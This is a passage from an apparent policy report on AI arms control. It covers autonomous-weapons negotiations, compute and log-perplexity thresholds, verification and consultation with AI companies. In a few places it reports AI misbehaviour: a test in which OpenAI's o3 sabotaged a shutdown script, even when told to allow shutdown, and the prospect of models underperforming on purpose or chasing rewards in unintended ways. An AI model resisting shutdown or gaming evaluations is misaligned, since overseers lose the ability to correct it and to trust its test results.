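States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate, according to Anews. But Russia, Israel and the United States would probably not join a treaty made that way, so some of the most advanced programmes would remain unrestricted.

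### Too early, or too useful?

Governments can resist limits on a technology because nobody understands it well enough to write them or because it is too valuable to give up, and Russia makes both arguments about military AI. In a June 2026 working paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) called it "premature" to discuss prohibitions until states agree on basic terms, including what "AI" means. It also listed at length what it sees as the advantages of AI: speeding up decisions, making strikes more accurate, replacing soldiers in dangerous places and helping to protect civilians.

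The paper draws most of these advantages, selectively, from a report by the UN secretary-general. It lists "reliability, safety and robustness" among AI's benefits a few paragraphs after rejecting "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective concepts that don't belong in the talks. Reliability should be clear enough to require if it can be counted as a benefit.

The expert group's report partly tests Russia's first argument. In September Russia joined the consensus on how to characterise autonomous weapons, which settled some of the terminology. A week later its delegate said that Russia's position on regulating them had not changed. He said that he saw no convincing case for preventive limits and that the weapons already had "big advantages", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia can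 still say that states disagree about the meaning of AI in general, but its case against limits on autonomous weapons seems to rest on military advantage.

Russia accepts some human control. Its paper suggests limiting a weapon's targets, area and operating time, and ensuring that someone can switch it off. Supporters of a treaty want many of the same measures but disagree with Russia over who decides. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. It also suspects that standards for "responsible" military AI would restrict other countries while letting the leading ones do as they like.

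The American position has changed in emphasis. In 2023 a State Department spokesman said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States feared a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving applications of a fast-developing technology in the countries that complied. By 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, American delegates were arguing that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that commanders remain accountable whatever the machine does, and that a fixed standard would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore it.

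In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that the right amount of supervision depends on the weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones at sea may have to fire before anyone can approve each shot, while a munition circling over a crowded city could wait for approval. This is a fair objection to a single rule for every weapon, but states could answer it by setting different rules for different weapons. Lavender also poses a problem for the American standard, because an officer who spends twenty seconds on each target exercises human judgement only in a formal sense.

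Supporters of a treaty, by contrast, cite uncertainty as a reason for limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable, so an army could not use a weapon without knowing what it would do. Austria told the September meeting that the technology was moving too fast to wait any longer.

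### Human control of nuclear weapons

An agreement on nuclear use looks easier because it needs fewer states, and they would be keeping human control they already have. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024, but nuclear diplomacy has not built on it. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then failed to agree on a final document at their regular review, and negotiators had already removed all language about AI from the draft.

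Without the language, the main nuclear treaty's latest review does not include a principle that two presidents accepted. Shaw and colleagues don't say who wanted it removed or why. Negotiators often cut disputed passages to save the rest of a text, so the removal isn't evidence that any nuclear power wants machines to decide on a launch.

Contacts between Washington and Beijing have been narrow. During the November talks in Geneva, the United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty. Discussing that principle is far from agreeing on what counts as control, which the 2024 statement also left open.

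Governments have also held summits on military AI outside the UN, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. At The Hague, the United States put forward a declaration of non-binding best practices for all military uses of AI, based on the Pentagon's own policies. Because a state can accept such practices without giving up a weapon, the summits can make progress while the treaty talks are stuck, but they restrain very little. Shaw and colleagues credit the summits with important work but warn that nuclear and biological dangers can be overlooked in such broad discussions. Russia calls the summits "destructive" because it believes a small group is using them to write standards to impose later on everyone else.

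### Who wants to cap frontier AI?

Proposals to slow or stop frontier AI development have come mostly from companies and researchers. Anthropic has called for a coordinated pause, and its chief executive wants authorities to be able to block training. The AI safety summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris drew governments' attention to the risks, but Shaw and colleagues note that this diplomacy has stayed very general.

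The American government moved away from such limits in 2025. Vice-President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In May the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on exporting AI technology, on the grounds that it would have stifled innovation. But in June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, after researchers at Amazon reportedly showed that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. The department acted without negotiating with anyone, and on evidence of a specific weakness, which negotiators trying to cap future models don't have.

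Vaynman and Volpe, who place AI in the arms control "dead zone", propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies as a middle course between a treaty and a free race in their contribution to Kreps and colleagues. The cartel would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut others out of valuable markets. The cartel would try to remove an obstacle to later agreements without capping capabilities itself, much as the divergence of space rockets and missiles did in the 1970s. But rockets and missiles diverged for engineering reasons, whereas armies would have to choose to label their AI even when they wanted to hide it.

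### Would China cheat?

Dodge, an analyst at a US policy institute, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, think governments should stop seeking such agreements. They argue that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party will prevent enforcement in China. They think China also wants it because it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so anything that slows everyone else would help it catch up.

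They add that AI can't be counted like missiles. The same model can help with a lawsuit, an email scam and the design of a protein in one day, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of that knowledge ended up in weapons programmes, and they expect a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation to spread technology in the same way. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and expertise while developing AI as fast as they can.

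The Soviet germ-weapons programme, which grew under a treaty while the American one stayed closed, is a strong precedent for the argument that rivals would cheat. The evidence that China would do the same with AI is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg infer it mainly from China's conduct in trade and from the records of Germany and the Soviet Union. In their example of the Treaty of Versailles, better inspections would not have been enough, because other governments knew in the years before the Second World War that Germany was breaking the treaty and lacked the will to respond.

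China's public position is more cooperative but not very specific. At the September meeting, its delegate supported new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a next step that everyone could accept, according to the United Nations. Its 2025 action plan, as Dodge and Hochberg describe it, offers cooperation, shared technology and common institutions. The plan is weak evidence that China strongly wants arms control, because sharing technology doesn't limit anyone's capabilities. In Geneva, Russia and the United States did more than China to resist a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a state planning to cheat has good reason to sound agreeable, and public statements can't rule that out.

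Dodge and Hochberg's policy needs some of the monitoring they consider hopeless. They say that computing power is not open to "inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict controls even on chips that have already been sold. They admit that current controls leak. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. The two positions conflict only partly, because it is easier to watch what allied companies sell than to count what a rival holds on its own territory. Even if governments enforce the controls well, Dodge and Hochberg expect the advantage to last ten years at most.

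The argument also applies much better to some limits than others. The United States could lose its lead if it capped its best models and China secretly did not. But keeping human control over nuclear launches would protect the United States from errors in its own software, even if China secretly did not do the same. A government might keep that rule whatever its rival did, just as Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for a treaty. A government that feared losing its leaders or weapons before anyone could give an order might, however, want an automatic response.

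Dodge and Hochberg also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI models may need to be treated as agents in their own right. If so, developing such models as fast as possible is risky for the United States even if China keeps none of its promises, but Dodge and Hochberg don't weigh that risk against the advantage of staying ahead.

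### Which objections could more knowledge remove?

Some objections do come from a lack of knowledge. States can settle definitions, and the expert group has partly done so for autonomous weapons. Russia says that targeting systems can hit fewer civilians than human crews do, and tests could show whether this is true if armies published the results. Evidence about frontier models could also narrow the dispute between Kreps and Brundage, which matters because someone who thinks a slow race is more dangerous than a fast one has little reason to support a cap.

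Better evidence could also make a limit harder to agree on. If tests showed that autonomous drones were accurate and hard to stop, the objection that they are poorly understood would disappear, but armies would want them more. France and Germany turned against the balloon ban in 1907 for much the same reason, once they had working airships.

Even a full understanding of the technology would not remove distrust, because governments still might not know whether a rival was obeying the rules. Checking would require inspections or some other way of seeing what the rival is doing, and inspections have drawbacks of their own. Better knowledge also would not change Russia's view that each state should decide for itself what human control means, because that view is about who has the authority to decide.

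One of the main arguments for a ban doesn't depend on how well the technology performs. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Governments that agree with her don't need to wait for test results. Evidence that the weapons kill more civilians might persuade the others, but they would have no reason to ban the weapons if they killed fewer.

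## How can a limit be written for a capability nobody can yet specify?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" as the company improves its training, but says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he doesn't know what they will be. Treaty drafters therefore can't list these capabilities. They have to base the limit on something they can specify today, such as a purpose, an action, an amount of computing power or a test score, and hope that the dangerous capability remains linked to it.

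### Purposes and actions

The chemical and biological treaties ban weapons by purpose, so they covered inventions that their drafters had never heard of. An AI rule on the same pattern might read:

> No party shall develop or keep an AI model, of whatever design, for the purpose of making chemical or biological weapons.

A ban by purpose would still cover a model trained by a new method, but the purpose would be hard to prove. Chemical inspectors can often infer purpose from the quantity of a chemical. Quantity doesn't help with a model, because one copy is enough, and the same model may help one chemist find a drug and another design a poison. The company that trained it could truthfully say it was intended for finding drugs. A ban by purpose suits a system built for a single job, such as launch software in a nuclear command post, much better than it suits a frontier model.

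Drafters can also leave the technology alone and restrict what people do with it:

> No party shall let an AI system attack a person unless a human operator has approved that target.

A rule that a human must approve each target could outlast several generations of drone, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. But it is hard to apply when armies act in ways its drafters didn't foresee. If an officer approves a list of 500 people and a drone swarm divides it up, for example, it is unclear whether a human has approved each target. The rule also lets armies keep the drones, and a software change could remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

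Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind for laboratories, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The rule can be written without knowing what the new model can do, but it would apply only to "significantly" more capable models, so somebody would still have to measure capability.

### A threshold that loses its force

Computing power is easier to measure, and governments can measure it before a model exists:

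> No party shall permit a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A limit set at this figure weakens over time because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose the number needed halves every eight months. Two years and three halvings after states sign an agreement, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. Any laboratory could then build it without exceeding the limit.

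The eight-month rate is an older estimate from the research group Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year. More recent central estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They assumed that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and took the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models. The slope averaged 0.168, while better methods added 0.297 units of ability a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, which its author says might change from one day to the next.

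| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Range after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²² |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. At one end the threshold holds for the full two years, and at the other a laboratory needs only 1/2,500 of what the rule allows. Much of the spread in Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from the slope, which differs a good deal between the three Llama families.

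The table may overstate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the transformer design that modern language models use and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save a larger share of computation as training runs grow. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from larger runs, which a cap would prevent, in which case the threshold would decay more slowly than the past rate implies. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

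Barnett is less hopeful about caps in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He catalogued 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop each. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. This count doesn't measure how much each innovation improved the models. If a couple produced most of the gains, a cap's effect would depend heavily on whether it blocked them.

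Events in 2026 suggest that the older rates are now too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. A cap on training computation would not directly limit such gains.

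### Computation that the threshold misses

Laboratories train models in stages, so a treaty that limits training compute must specify which stages count. If a laboratory uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and as many again for reinforcement learning, it exceeds a limit of 10²⁶ on all training but not the same limit on pretraining alone.

Training computation is also a poor guide to which models are best. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). A treaty with that threshold would not have covered most of the models that Anthropic, a leading laboratory, released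 that year.

Neither way of counting includes the computation that a finished model uses when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and Daley points out that this can add abilities without another training run. A state could train a model just under the threshold and then run it for longer on each problem, or run thousands of copies together. Drafters could cap this computation too, but inspectors would then have to monitor the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

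### Measuring the model instead

Pachocki proposes limiting a property of the trained model, its log-perplexity. This measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A score of 0.70 counts the same whether the developer reached it with cleverer methods or more chips. For this reason a METR researcher, speaking personally, called the measure "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

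A rule along these lines might read:

> No developer shall train a model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 on an agreed text until independent evaluators confirm that they can monitor such models reliably.

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects the next surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. So the limit would sit just above the range where he expects abilities he can't describe. This is a clever way to draft the limit, but it might not give evaluators long to prepare. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes about five months at the new one.

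The measure has a serious weakness, because it covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's scores and explaining why he would not base a limit on them alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.876 and a capability score of 137. A limit that barred models with a log-perplexity below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

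A limit on pretraining would also change what laboratories do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's worries. Laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. They could also use the wait to improve their training methods, and might jump well past the limit when it rose.

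Pachocki himself raises another difficulty. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Evenly spaced limits on the score would therefore allow a larger increase in ability at each step.

An index built from many tests of the finished model would at least reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. That error rate may be acceptable for a warning that prompts closer inspection, but a treaty that halted training on such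 evidence would soon lose the companies' cooperation. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose, and Pachocki expects stronger models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. A combination is harder to game than a single number but also harder to negotiate, because two governments would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

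### Declaring large training runs

Governments that can't agree on a cap could settle for warning. In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, worked through an agreement between the United States and China that would limit nobody's capabilities. In one sentence it might read:

> Each party shall declare any training run above the agreed number of operations before it starts, and shall open that run to monitoring.

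Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records of chip use that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of each country's chips and could ask for managed access if they didn't match. A large run that a state had not declared would be a violation even if the model was harmless.

Daley says this could work only if both governments expect the competition to continue and neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a monopoly would have no reason to sign, because warning its rival would only weaken its own advantage. A simpler form of warning already has some support. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although such a hotline would be used only after an incident had started.

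A declaration rule becomes less effective over time, just as a cap does. If a dangerous ability comes to need only 10²⁴ operations, nobody has to declare the run that produces it. Lowering the threshold should be easier than under a cap, because a laboratory that declares a run can still carry it out, but many more data centres would come under monitoring. Daley regards training computation as a useful sign for the near term and expects the parties will have to change what they monitor.

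His main argument is that the usual difficulties of verification make one another worse. A monitor checking whether a run stayed under the threshold may also learn how many chips a country has, how fast it could mobilise them, and which sites do secret work. Even bland reports could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected state therefore discloses less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Officials and legislators who dislike the agreement cite that doubt and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

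The 1963 test ban talks show how political the standard of proof can be. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman described a minimum amount of monitoring that a deal needs and a maximum that states will tolerate. Daley adds that both can move during the negotiation. Doubt raises the minimum, while better analysis of leaked details lowers the maximum. A more powerful monitor could therefore make agreement less likely.

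The loop isn't inevitable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors of civilian nuclear sites at first concentrated on places governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments responded to the doubt by accepting much more intrusive checks, and the system survived. But that system had been running for decades, and an AI agreement would have to get through its first round of doubt without that history.

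### Filterability

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the fact that matters, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold, from everything else, because it isn't enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see by accident. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

If a device in a data centre sends out only a yes or a no each week, one answer gives away very little. But after a year the other side has 52 answers, and can compare them with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the laboratory trains its models. Daley therefore wants tests of what leaks when someone asks repeatedly and combines the answers with other information.

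He acknowledges that much of this is unproven. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method works for a whole monitoring regime when a hostile state is trying to defeat it. Cryptographers can build proofs that reveal nothing except whether a statement is true, but only under stated assumptions, and these proofs can't determine how much risk Washington or Beijing should accept. Filters also can't restrict what a country's spies learn by other routes.

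### What verification research has produced

Designs for checking an AI agreement are further along than the equipment needed to carry them out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but thought that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, could often substitute for them. Relying on physical access makes verification possible sooner, but it involves the intrusion that governments most dislike.

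*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must account for what known data centres are doing, and they must establish that no one is hiding other data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The report proposes six overlapping layers of checks, so that a cheater who defeats one still faces others. The layers include functions built into the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that record things like power consumption. Engineers might be able to fit some of the external devices to existing chips that are not themselves secure. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

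Baker recommended starting with a limited system whose powers could grow, and developing methods of protecting secrets before those methods are needed. Daley wants agencies, laboratories and chip makers to run joint trials in short cycles. He notes that a group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas for the nuclear test ban before those ideas became part of its verification system, and thinks this would be too slow for AI.

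People have tried one low-technology method in earnest, which is to put outside evaluators inside a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, with bank supervisors as the precedent. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic then used its right to remove confidential material from the report. According to Infobae, METR said this took out most of the evidence it considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

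This is the beginning of Daley's loop, and it happened even though the company had invited the nonprofit in. The arrangement produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached alone. But an inspector from a rival government would get less access, and fewer people would trust that inspector's account of the missing pages.

### Limits that expire

When nobody can say which rule will still make sense in five years, drafters can make the rule temporary. Governments can accept a temporary limit more easily because they give up less. In the drone example, a government that put its chance of winning at 0.7 expected to gain 1 from racing and refused a permanent ban. A two-year ban would only postpone that gain, so the government might sign one in return for something small.

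The limit could lapse just when the technology becomes valuable, as the ban on bombing from balloons did. A government that has learned by then that it would win will let the ban expire. The ban would have delayed the race without stopping the weapon, but the delay might be worth having if both sides used it to develop better safeguards.

Much depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. Compare two endings for the same treaty:

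> This limit shall end after two years unless all parties renew it.

> This limit shall continue, and the parties shall review it every two years.

The first wording lets a single state that has pulled ahead end the limit by doing nothing, while the second requires it to withdraw openly, which gives other governments some warning. States that expect to be ahead will prefer the first, so the second is harder to get signed, even though the limit would last longer under it.

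The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement can outlast its initial term. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of its members could choose only between extending it for further fixed periods and extending it indefinitely. In 1995 they made it permanent. Extending it was easier than extending an AI limit would be, because the treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a strong reason to want it to continue.

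Review clauses can also correct an outdated threshold. If the computation needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold reviewed every two years can become 100 times too high between reviews. Reviewing it every six months would limit the error to about threefold. Governments seldom amend treaties that fast, so drafters might prefer a threshold that drops automatically, say to a tenth each year. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then fall to 10²⁴ after two years. But nobody knows the right rate, and on Epoch AI's range for it, the new threshold could be 25 times too strict or 25 times too loose. A technical committee that could reset the threshold would do better, if governments were willing to give it that power.

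Pachocki's limit ends when monitoring reaches a milestone, not on a set date. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This ties the length of the limit to the problem it is meant to solve, which a fixed date can't do. But someone has to certify that the milestone has been met, and both a laboratory waiting to train its next model and a rival that wants it to keep waiting have an interest in that decision.

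## What could consultation between governments and AI companies achieve?

Limiting AI development would require deciding what counts as a large training run, how much an inspector may see, and when monitoring is good enough for the next run to start. Governments have reason to consult AI companies on these decisions because the companies have most of the relevant information. They also have reason to doubt what the companies tell them, because the companies would be bound by the resulting rules.

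### What companies could tell governments, and one another

One use of consultation is to tell governments what the technology is likely to do. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons specialists are needed to judge whether it is dangerous. A company might see that its model can troubleshoot a method of growing bacteria without knowing that problems with the same method delayed past weapons programmes.

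Companies already share some of this information. In congressional testimony, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described how the company tested models with a US government agency before releasing them. This gave the government information about the models, but Anthropic kept full control over whether and when to release them.

Governments also have to check what companies tell them. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Anthropic's own tests in August 2026 suggested that its models had started to improve faster, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. METR's evaluators, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, later found an acceleration too. In this case the company was probably right, but outsiders needed access to its internal data to confirm it.

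Better forecasts won't always help governments reach an agreement. In the drone example, the more likely the weapon was to be decisive, the less confidence a government needed to refuse a ban.

Consultation can also reveal that rivals would accept the same limit. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows about the concern and knows that everyone else does. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

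How much this helps depends on what each company would do if the others stopped. If every company would rather stop together than go ahead alone, learning that the others feel the same may be enough for them to stop. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two drone governments, in which each company does best by carrying on while the others stop. In that case, a company that planned to cheat would also endorse the limit, so an endorsement means little unless the company also does something a cheater would be reluctant to do, such as admitting outside evaluators.

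Choosing definitions and thresholds reduces uncertainty about what a rule covers, but not about what AI will do. Engineers can help by telling drafters, for example, whether a company's records separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. Companies are already working among themselves on the separate question of how much risk to accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, consults its member firms to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, according to Communications of the ACM. All six firms it lists build or sell AI.

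Trial inspections show whether inspectors would detect cheating, and they help companies make inspections less burdensome. Protecting trade secrets and preparing national laws only make a limit easier to obey. They don't help anyone predict what AI will do or whether a rival will keep its word.

Making compliance less burdensome can still decide whether a government signs. In the drone example, a government refused inspections that would reveal secrets worth more than 2. If companies help to redesign the inspections so that they reveal secrets worth 1 instead of 2.5, the government accepts, even though it has learned nothing new about the drone. National laws matter too, because inspectors need a legal right to enter and companies need to know what to report.

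### The process begun at Asilomar

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction at Asilomar, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. More than 100 people attended from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and research institutes, according to CNS's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The conference programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (CNS, 2026), lists speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Swiss foreign ministry and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. OpenAI's speaker, Richard Johnson, had been a deputy assistant secretary of defence. Shaw and colleagues, who helped to organise the meeting, write that a few laboratories have begun hiring people to think about these dangers, but that qualified people are scarce.

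The conference secretariat published its seven principles in June. They cover human survival, human control of nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and strategic stability, the duties of AI developers, ethical monitoring, global inclusion, and protection against disinformation and attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. The full text, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), is more specific. It recommends that civilian and military authorities be able to audit any AI that supports nuclear decisions, and that states deploy new nuclear command systems only "when they are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". Engineers could apply that requirement if somebody devised a test for it, but the principles don't include one.

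The secretariat drew on the discussions but adopted the principles itself, so the principles don't commit the people who attended. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but they don't name the companies or states. A continuing process is also much easier to endorse than a rule. A second conference will follow in April 2027, with the UN institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. The organisers want to bring in companies and investors that don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

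### Biologists, physicists and seismologists

The organisers chose Asilomar for its history. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the dangers, and scientists largely complied. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One such precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The next year the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

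The biologists had stopped the experiments before they met, which gave everyone a reason to finish quickly. They could also speak for their own laboratories, and most depended on a public funder that could enforce the result. Nobody stopped training AI models for the 2026 conference, and a company's safety specialist can't promise that the company will stop.

The 1975 meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda, while the Soviet Union was starting to use the new methods to make them. An anniversary summit in February 2025 discussed them and led to a public appeal against developing, stockpiling or using them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

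Shaw and colleagues also take inspiration from Pugwash, the scientists' movement that later arranged visits to chemical plants. It grew out of a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Twenty-two participants, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. They came as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas without formally committing their governments.

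In 1962 American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders in each other's countries to detect underground nuclear tests, which might reduce the need for inspections. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. The idea improved the options but didn't settle the argument over how many inspections to hold.

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) describes AI as an arena of strategic competition, like nuclear weapons before it. It is closer to the 1955 manifesto than to the meetings that followed. Few of the physicists at those meetings owned shares in a company that a test ban would have hurt, an advantage that AI forums lack.

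Seismologists did the most practical work. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could pool earthquake data to detect underground explosions. The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984 stations exchanged mainly summary measurements, in 1991 they added full recordings, and from 1995 they ran a working version of the system the group proposed. For most of this time, governments were not seriously negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. When they began in 1994, they had a tested design, which became the core of the treaty's monitoring network. The network has since detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although the treaty has not taken effect.

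The seismologists' two decades of work let governments move fast once they wanted a treaty, though it did not bring about the negotiations. AI specialists could prepare in the same way, but the Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. The seismologists also had a more stable subject, because an underground explosion shook the ground in much the same way in 1996 as in 1976.

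### Should AI researchers lead?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control has reduced past dangers but that its specialists lack the tools for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

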